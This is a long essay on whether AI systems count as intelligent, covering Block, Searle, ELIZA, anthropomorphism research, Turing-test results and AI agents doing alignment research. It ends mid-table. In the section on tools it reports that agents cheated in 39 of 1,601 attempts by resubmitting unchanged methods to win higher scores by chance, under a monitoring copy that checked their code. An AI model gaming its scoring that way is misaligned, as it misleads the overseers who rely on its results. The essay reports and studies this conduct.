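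Nobody could build this machine. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that if someone defines intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, a single conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, even if it can't be built.

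The argument is very strong as a refutation of the definition, but weaker against the inference Chen and colleagues make about actual machines. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Copeland and Proudfoot making this point in defence of Turing, who in their view claimed only that a machine that does well in the game in fact thinks. A table too big to exist can't explain anything a real machine says. Maudlin answers that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being so large. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

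Block also made a distinction that supports the other side. He wrote that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than its builders'. A language model is much more like this learning machine than like his table, because it acquired its abilities by training and nobody wrote its answers in advance.

McDermott goes further and says we can't dismiss even the table. Suppose a computer automatically converted a program that modelled a human mind into a table that gave the same replies. He argues that we should be willing to credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the program. This seems to credit the table with too much. A printed table of logarithms stores the results of calculations but doesn't calculate when someone reads a number from it. McDermott does show that the answers in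 such a table need not come from human authors, as they do in Block's.

Maudlin's principle that the mechanism is evidence still holds, but this evidence can count for intelligence as well as against it. We can tell wax fruit from real fruit by cutting both open, and researchers have begun to examine the inner workings of language models. A contributor to Leiter Reports cites work by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that its models plan before they produce their words. Critics who think mechanism matters have to take such findings into account.

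### The Chinese room and the two black boxes

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. If his argument works, it counts against all programs, whereas Block's look-up table argument counts against only one kind. Searle still thought that machines could think, because he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

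The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including its rules and store of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. His opponents say that his not understanding Chinese still doesn't settle whether the larger process does, and the two sides have never agreed. For the question of intelligence, it matters more that Searle's argument is about understanding. The room answers questions in Chinese well, so a person who means competence by "intelligence" can accept the whole argument and still call the room intelligent.

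The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, answers Chen and colleagues with Searle's point that a computer responds to the physical form of symbols (syntax) and never to their meaning (semantics). Feser compares AI to stage magic. However astonishing Penn and Teller's tricks become, we know they are not real magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. In the same way, he argues, better AI is only a better simulation. He adds that Chen and colleagues define intelligence too loosely to exclude simulations, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would let in pyrite.

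Feser is right about the definition, but his comparison with magic assumes what he needs to prove. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, while the two sides dispute whether computation can amount to thought. Nerve cells also respond to physical signals, not meanings, and a reader of Feser's blog asked how people come to grasp meaning when they learn words only through physical contact with the world. Until a critic explains that, the same objection can be raised against human understanding.

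Alfredo Vannacci's reply to Chen and colleagues, *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, does not depend on a theory of meaning. Vannacci argues that they treat human minds and language models as two black boxes, to be judged by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, so when a person behaves intelligently we have no explanation other than intelligence. We do have another explanation for a language model's behavior, because engineers designed it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is a sufficient explanation, and that anyone who wants to establish that a machine is intelligent must show that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

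It is hard to see how anything physical could pass this test. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would show that people had never been intelligent. A full account of a mechanism doesn't have to rule out intelligence, and may explain how the mechanism produces it. We also know less about the models' mechanism than Vannacci suggests. "Predicting the next token" describes the task engineers set, not the processes a model developed to do it. Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful". Developers also now train many models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, as well as by prediction. Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, since each of us has first-hand knowledge of at least one human mind. That difference justifies more caution about machines, but it doesn't justify concluding that they aren't intelligent.

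### Could any machine satisfy the critic?

Some critics rule out machine intelligence in principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Feser calls his own objection a conceptual point about the methods of AI, so nothing a machine does could count against it. Another reader of his blog asked him to name a behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never show. If no such behaviour exists, Feser may still be right about what machines are, but he can't cite their mistakes as evidence, since he wouldn't accept their successes as evidence against him.

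Other critics say roughly what would change their minds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions and self-directed pursuit of goals. One contributor to Leiter Reports expected many doubters to become much less hesitant if a machine could reliably handle every non-manual job and social interaction. Block asked for a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, and admitted that he could not say much more. That was enough to exclude the lookup table, as he intended, but it is not enough to exclude a language model, because a critic who rejects a mechanism for lacking something should be able to say what it lacks.

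One way to check a proposed standard for intelligence is to apply it to people. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell proposed that real intelligence does "more with less", by compressing what it knows and reasoning by analogy across subjects. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) objects that this would disqualify nearly all intelligent human action, since human expertise is mostly narrow and brittle. If the paper is right about human expertise, a critic must either lower the standard for machines or admit that few people meet it.

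It is also unclear what failure would have changed the minds of Chen and colleagues. They excuse each shortcoming by pointing to humans who share it, for example Hawking for the lack of movement and people with false memories for the invented facts. Each comparison may be fair, but no ordinary person has all these limitations at once. David Duffy, writing on Daily Nous, likened language models to patients with several neurological deficits, including the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and thought such a patient could still be generally intelligent. Someone else might reasonably think enough deficits together would make "general" misleading.

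The disagreement over whether AI systems are intelligent may have no single right answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any way of combining these abilities into one score is arbitrary. A person who gives most weight to mathematics and programming will think that machines easily qualify, while one who cares more about lasting memory and knowing one's own limits may think they don't. Neither has to be motivated by pride or fear. But a refusal based on a particular shortcoming should weaken when machines overcome it, and a person who immediately finds a new reason to refuse gives others grounds to doubt that the old one was the real reason.

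### Exaggerated claims

Armer thought that rivalry explained some of the hostility to intelligent machines, but he also blamed the industry for some of the distrust. Manufacturers had made exaggerated claims for their computers, so people who had heard those claims had reason to doubt new ones.

Companies still have an incentive to call their software "AI". *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to Chen and colleagues, says that people did not call neural networks "AI" in the 1990s and that companies now do so for marketing reasons. As the name spread to ordinary software, people needed a new term, "artificial general intelligence", for what they had once meant by "AI". The computer-vision specialist on Leiter Reports repeats a joke from the field that you tell scientists you work in machine learning and investors you work in AI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suspect that commercial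 interests have also encouraged weaker definitions of general intelligence, which make it easier to announce that it has arrived.

Chen and colleagues believe that commerce also distorts judgement in the opposite direction. Companies want products that are perfectly reliable and learn instantly, and people who adopt those demands as a test of intelligence expect more of a machine than of any human. The two complaints are compatible, because when a company promises a flawless digital expert, its customers learn to see every flaw as a broken promise. Someone whom sellers have misled several times is right to doubt their next announcement, but she has less reason to doubt what she sees when she gives the machine a problem of her own and checks the answer.

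## The view that people see minds in machines too readily

In 1950, Turing expected people to refuse to call a clever machine intelligent. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the opposite worry about ELIZA, a much simpler program he had written to hold typed conversations in English. He had trouble persuading some of its users that it wasn't human.

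### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966) explained how his program ELIZA worked. It searched each sentence for keywords from a list and applied a rule attached to the most important one it found. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", one rule split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule dropped the first part, changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and put a stock phrase at the front, so ELIZA printed "What makes you think I hate you". Neither rule used the meaning of "hate", and both would have treated "admire" or "owe money to" the same way. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program usually printed an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on".

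ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and so credited it with insight they had supplied themselves.

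Weizenbaum concluded that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". He saw some danger in this, because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to what computers printed. The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect.

The most famous example comes from Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion, but she may just have wanted privacy from her employer, as she would when writing a diary. He also says in the same paper that he told new users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to step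 out of that role. In a 1976 book quoted by Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Weizenbaum called his users' reactions "powerful delusional thinking". That may fit the users who insisted that ELIZA was human, but it is harsh on people who were doing as he had asked.

Weizenbaum thought the real test of understanding was whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what they were told, and ELIZA failed it because it discarded nearly everything users typed. By 1967 he had a new version that could work out the surface area of a ball, after checking with the user that a ball is a sphere, and he was willing to say that this version understood what it was told. ELIZA is therefore good evidence that conversation alone can fool people, but it gives no reason to dismiss a language model that solves a new problem correctly.

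### Three causes of anthropomorphism

People also see human traits in cars, pets and the weather, and some do this much more than others. In 2007 the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory to explain the differences.

The first factor is knowledge. People know more about human beings, and especially about themselves, than about any other kind of agent, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a robot's human shape, voice or gestures make this knowledge come to mind more easily.

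The second is the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes an experiment in which people read about gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and ascribed more human traits to the unpredictable ones. According to the same paper, ascribing such traits to a thing also makes it seem more predictable, which would give people a reason to keep doing it.

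The third factor is the need for company. People who lack human connection are more likely to see social qualities in nonhuman things.

All three factors seem to apply to chatbots. A chatbot replies in fluent, ordinary language, its exact answers are hard to predict, and it is available at night when friends are asleep. If the theory is right, the second factor also helps to explain the reluctance Turing expected of experts, who have less need of a human model to make sense of a machine. Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules in the hope of producing the same reluctance in readers who had thought the program intelligent. He was right about ELIZA, which consisted only of those rules.

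The theory is about when people attribute human traits to nonhumans, not whether they are right to do so. For example, a lonely man may be quicker than other people to conclude that his dog enjoys his company, but he may still be right.

### Social behaviour without belief

Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a computer program, and the people in the experiments on computers as social actors also knew they were dealing with computers. In one experiment, reported in *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert. The students then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the items again. The researchers had told half of them that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be judged only on their own work.

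The computer gave all the students the same information, but those who shared an evaluation with it felt more like its teammates, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its own. Simply labelling a student and a computer as the same "blue team" did not have these effects.

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of such experiments, in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. Nass and Moon argued that people were applying social habits without thinking, and that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. If so, the experiments give little support to the view that people believe in machine minds too readily.

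Even the behaviour may be less robust than it first appeared. In the original politeness experiment, published in 1994, people who evaluated a computer tutor on the tutor's own machine gave it an average score of 5.6. Those who evaluated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as if they felt freer to criticise it there. Each group had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7.

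Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, but admits that today's participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The first result may also have been due to chance, because the groups were small. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. That is plausible, but a study of desktop computers can't confirm it.

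### Calling a language model a companion

A more direct way to test belief is to change what people hear about a machine without changing the machine. Allison Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. (This is not the Chen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment.) In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to four groups of about 117. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The fourth group watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data.

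Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. Its ratings were higher for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities hardly differed (1.14 against 1.12). The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those out, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

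In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time, before rating the models, some participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among participants who had watched the companion video, using Theta lowered the average cognitive rating from 5.83 to 5.41.

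The experiment shows that a few minutes of framing can change what people believe about a machine's mind, but not that people usually believe too much. Even after the companion video, the average emotional rating was close to the bottom of the scale, so most viewers still largely denied that language models have emotions. Ratings for cognitive abilities such as reasoning and intelligence were much higher, but those may be accurate.

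Beliefs about minds also had little to do with trust. People who watched the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7). In the second experiment, all four groups accepted Theta's answers about three-quarters of the time.

### Motives for seeing a mind

The argument about pride rests on the assumption that people lose something by admitting a machine is intelligent, but they can also lose something by denying that it has a mind. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every evening for a year would find it more comfortable to believe that the machine understands, because deciding that nobody was listening would mean losing a friend and might make them feel foolish.

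Attachment doesn't require that belief, though. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, observe that language models can produce a strong sense of connection even in users who know they are talking to an AI. They also describe clinical cases in which chatbots confirmed and elaborated users' false beliefs until the users developed delusions. Belief that the AI was conscious, or even all-knowing, was prominent in many of these cases, as was emotional or romantic attachment. Clinical reports can't show how common this is, and they leave it unclear whether attachment led to the belief in a conscious machine or the belief came first.

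Companies have a commercial motive to encourage people to see minds in machines. Peters notes that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertise it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", while stating on a page of their website that it is not a sentient being. Peters calls this strategic pretence, implying that a machine has a mind in order to attract users while being ready to deny it. If users find the conversations more meaningful as a result, they may become more attached, use the product more and bring in more revenue. This marketing resembles the companion video, except that customers may see it many times.

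How much a company gains this way depends on what it sells. People who watched the tool video showed more trust, which suggests that a firm selling software to accountants might do better to call it a tool. A firm selling companionship can hardly do the same, because few people want a tool as a companion.

People may also say that a chatbot has a mind without believing it. According to Peters, a survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, a member of a Replika fan forum may be showing loyalty to the group, and a user may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters. Such statements make people look more credulous than they are. By the same reasoning, some people who deny machine minds may be showing loyalty to other sceptics, which would make sincere denial look more common than it is.

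### Whether both views can be right

Motivated denial and excessive readiness to see minds are opposite errors, but both can be common. They conflict only if each is supposed to be the usual error about the same capacity, among the same people and in the same circumstances. For example, a translator who lives alone might take comfort in her certainty that the companion chatbot she talks to at night is fond of her. At work, she might insist that her employer's new translation program, which threatens her income, understands nothing and merely shuffles words.

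A person can also make both judgements about the same machine at once. Peters notes that a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

Using humans as the model for every mind can lead to both errors. A person who hears a machine express sympathy fluently may infer that it has feelings, because in humans the two usually go together. If the machine then makes a mistake that no educated adult would make, the person may infer, for the same reason, that it is stupid. Weizenbaum described something similar in conversations between people, where a listener explains away a partner's odd replies until this becomes too hard, then decides that the partner is "not, after all, as smart as I thought". The lower ratings people gave after using Theta's faulty answers fit this pattern.

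To say that people credit machines with too much, one has to know which mental qualities the machines have. Weizenbaum knew this about ELIZA because he had written all its rules. Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. According to Peters, most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, so there are good grounds for saying that someone who is certain a chatbot loves her is overestimating it. The evidence that current systems are intelligent is much stronger, and people who consider them intelligent may be right. The view is more convincing about feelings than about intelligence.

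Researchers can still show that a judgement is biased, without settling what the machine is like, if they find that it changes with something irrelevant, such as how lonely the person is or whether a video used the word "companion". Experiments on threat use the same logic to look for bias in the other direction. A poll average can't replace these experiments, because opposite biases may cancel out. If half the respondents rate a machine two points too high because they are lonely, and the other half rate it two points too low because they are proud, the average will be right even though every respondent is wrong.

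## What speaking, using tools and designing successors would show

Anyone who says that people credit machines with too much or too little intelligence needs some account of what machines can do. Speaking sensibly, using tools and designing better machines matter especially, because people have taken each of these abilities as a sign of intelligence at one time or another.

### Speech

The philosopher René Descartes argued in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that people could always tell a machine from a human by its speech. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, even one that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out that it was hurt when you touched it in another. But he thought no machine could arrange its words "so as appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", which even the dullest human being can do (translation reproduced in *Descartes's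 Method for Certainty of Knowledge*).

His reason was that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, while human reason works in any situation. He thought no machine could hold enough parts to respond to everything people might say to it. This was a sensible view of clockwork, but it is wrong about digital computers. Turing called these universal machines because one computer can carry out any computing process, given the right program and enough storage, without new parts for each task. A language model uses the same network to answer questions about tax law and about sonnets, and no engineer prepared either answer.

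Descartes proposed speech as a test that could show something was not human. He did not say what to conclude if a machine passed, because he thought none would.

In earlier experiments with Turing's three-player game, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested newer models with 126 psychology students and 158 people from a website for paid research participants, and this study is the source of the 73 per cent figure for GPT-4.5. Each interrogator typed messages to a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which they thought was human. A later experiment with 205 new participants lasted fifteen minutes and used GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the percentage of games in which the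 interrogator took the AI system for the human, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| System | Persona prompt | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | No | 21 | not tested |

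The persona prompt told a model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the model knew only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some background such as recent news. GPT-4.5 met the 70 per cent limit in Turing's forecast about 25 years late, and met it overall even without the persona, since interrogators were then right 64 per cent of the time. (Among the students alone it just missed, at 72 per cent.)

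The interrogators may not have been judging intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Interrogators were most often right when they based their verdict on how a player handled questions or on something the player didn't know, so a model that displayed all its knowledge would have revealed that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer enough to pass for a human.

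A sceptic can add that people wrote the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because the model has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But that person had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen admit that the humans might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

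Spoken conversation is harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84 per cent of dialogues between a person and a machine, but only 70 per cent of dialogues between two people. Turing's game excludes voices, however, and a machine with an odd voice may still speak sensibly.

Gonçalves argues that Turing meant the game to illustrate an argument, not as an end in itself. In the same 1950 paper, Turing described a more direct test of understanding, the oral examination, which shows whether a student has learnt something "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner questions a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do, since it scans equally well, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Current language models answer such questions easily on almost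 any subject. This removes Descartes's reason for denying that machines understand, which was that they would not answer well. A sceptic can still argue, as Searle did, that good answers do not prove understanding.

### Tools

Benjamin Franklin is said to have called man a tool-making animal. Some other animals also use tools, so tool use is a poor way to distinguish humans, though it can still be a sign of intelligence. Using an unfamiliar tool well requires understanding what a task needs, choosing something that meets that need and noticing when it hasn't worked.

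An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, with a description of what each tool does and what information it needs. Only the program can run the tools, so the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or some lines of code, and the program runs the tool and gives the model the output. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle continues until the model writes that the task is finished or time runs out.

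In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One task was to stop a small language model from agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, a habit called sycophancy.

Each agent began by reading a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods that other agents had tried. It then searched the web, ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper on the best one. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods had the small model produce non-sycophantic answers and then trained it on them. The agent wrote code to carry out its method, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked it for cheating. After about half an hour of training, a separate evaluator tested the small model and rejected any method that had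 made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The evaluator's score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method had achieved. If the small model scored 40 per cent on a test before training and 55 per cent afterwards, it had gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so the fraction was a quarter. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. An agent that had greatly improved the model's results on two tests but left a third unchanged therefore scored zero overall, though it could see from the separate results which test to work on. It recorded the outcome in a memory file and started again.

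On two other problems, the agents did change course in response to results, abandoning their usual training method once a different one began to score better. A thermostat also responds to feedback, but only by switching the heating on or off, whereas these agents had to work out what a poor score meant and write a new program.

The best evidence that agents can manage this with tools and problems unlike those in their training comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games whose rules a player has to discover by playing. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the games came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and it needed fewer actions than a typical human on 96 per cent of the levels it completed. The games' makers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to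 win, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got this score with an adapter from OpenAI that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. This was a form of help, though human players also remember what they were just thinking.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues caught the alignment agents using their tools to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was dishonest, but the agent had to understand how the scoring worked to do it.

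An agent can be judged by what it does with tools that people made, just as we judge an accountant by what she does with a spreadsheet. Making a tool requires something more, because the maker has to imagine a thing that doesn't exist yet and work out how it would help. But an agent that writes a program to solve a problem has made a tool, so in software the distinction between using a tool and making one is hard to draw. Other agents also produced the survey that the alignment agents consulted. When Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues removed it from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 21 per cent of the possible improvement instead of 29. There was only one run under each condition, but the result suggests that the agents had made something useful to one another. People still supplied the computers, the evaluator and the goal.

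### Successors

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were developing as animal species do, only much faster, and would one day rule over us. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help. He says that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, but nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system.

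Butler's machines improve because people keep building better ones. The machines don't have to design anything themselves, so their improvement doesn't show that any of them is intelligent. Natural selection has similarly produced better eyes and wings without any understanding of how they work.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, thought a machine could design its own successor. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, and then of the baby Newton. We could educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed and "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine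 as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than we can, and these could design better ones still.

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but a machine that helps to design its successor isn't necessarily ultraintelligent, or even generally intelligent, because it might be good at designing computer chips and nothing else. What matters is how the machine arrives at an improvement. Turing compared the search for a good learning machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". A machine is designing if it can do this,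 rather than making random changes and keeping whatever works, which is closer to Butler's evolution.

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. They also help train new models. Zeeb (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* that Astra was OpenAI's first release for which earlier models supervised the training. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues compared AI agents with people at this kind of work. The team paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for correcting some of the faults that the agents also worked on. On all seven faults for which the researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

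The contest was uneven, as the study acknowledges, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents' success therefore came partly from trial and error, and many of their methods followed the dominant approach in published research. But when a language model rated novelty, the agents' winning methods for two of the faults scored about the same as the human ideas (39 against 36, and 42 against 41).

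The same study includes an early test of a machine working on a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the unfinished model to 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten faults.

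This is a real contribution to a successor, but far from designing one. People had already built Opus 4.8 and given it some alignment training. They chose the faults and the audit, and allowed Sonnet 5 to create training data but not to invent new training methods. To design a successor unaided, a system would have to decide what the new model should be able to do, choose its structure and data, run the training and judge whether the result was good enough. No public evidence shows a system doing all of this. But no single engineer does it either, because large models are built by big teams using other people's discoveries. Designing a successor unaided is therefore too strict a test of intelligence. A better test is whether AI systems can do the parts of the work that need the most judgement.

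The evidence suggests that AI systems are worse than human researchers at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers had discussed their disagreements first, and the test used only preferences they said they held strongly. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing.

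Experts can be wrong about a proposal, but *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that machines see merit that people overlook. It compared the ideas that AI agents proposed with the papers that researchers went on to write. Experts who did not know which was which judged the AI proposals that matched no later human work to be less feasible, and less likely to succeed, than human papers that the agents had failed to anticipate. The comparison probably favours the humans, because their papers describe finished work, but it suggests that the machines' unusual ideas are often just worse.

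The agents judged proposals poorly but still beat experienced researchers, probably because they didn't need to know in advance which idea was good. Each attempt took half an hour of training and produced a score, so they could try many bad ideas before finding a good one. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only after days of work, because each experiment takes much longer. A sceptic can fairly say that current systems are better at improving a successor when someone has defined the improvement than at deciding what is worth improving.

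### The intelligence of the maker

A sceptic can accept everything these systems do and still say that the intelligence belongs to their makers. The mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the classic version of this objection in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

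Turing answered that machines often surprised him. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from his own creativity and was no credit to the machine. But he thought they also wrongly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A person can write every rule in a program without knowing what the rules will produce. Good mentions a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal without drawing any extra lines. It treated the triangle and its mirror image as two triangles and showed that they were congruent. Good thought some computer proofs of the time were better than any the programmers would have found.

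Lovelace's objection is strongest when the maker has put the answers in, as Block's programmers did with their table of conversations, and weaker when the machine learns. Turing proposed to start with a program like a child's mind and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to be able to predict some of the pupil's behaviour but to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it. Teachers contribute a great deal to what their pupils can do, but we still credit a pupil who solves a problem that defeated the teacher. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

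But the teacher's ignorance can't be what makes the pupil intelligent. Good suggested that we tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers don't fully understand the logic of its decision. That may describe how people talk, but by that standard a machine would stop making judgements as soon as somebody explained how it made them. Turing remarked that most programs we could put into a computer would do things we can't make sense of, so intelligence also requires good results.

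A language model learns from text by millions of people, far more teachers than Turing imagined. One could call it a reflection of all of them, including those who first had the ideas it uses. This objection is better than Lovelace's and explains much of what the models know. But educated people also get most of their knowledge from others, and models have now proved theorems that none of the people who wrote their training text had managed to prove.

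The objection is harder to make when the maker is a machine. If a machine's intelligence only reflects its maker's, then whatever Sonnet 5 gave Opus 4.8 reflects the intelligence of Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 must have some. A sceptic can reply that Sonnet 5 merely passed on what it had received from people, which is partly true, since it used public datasets and pursued a goal that people had set. But in the experiments on small models, the rules forbade training a model on the agents' own answers or on those of any stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods used material that the small model had generated itself. The small models therefore improved because an agent had found a good way to train them.

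No one had ordered the agents to use those methods either. The agents produced more methods than the researchers could check by rerunning them, so the researchers required a short, readable paper on each one. They knew what result they had asked for but had to learn from the agents how the agents had obtained it. Lovelace's objection still applies to the goal, which came from people.

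## Whether people now call AI intelligent

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. A third said better, 29 per cent said worse and 25 per cent said about the same, so more than half thought AI was at least as good as the average person. The poll also covered particular kinds of question and some well-known people, and the table gives some of the results in percentages.

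| Comparison | AI better | AI worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking: the average person | 33 | 29 |
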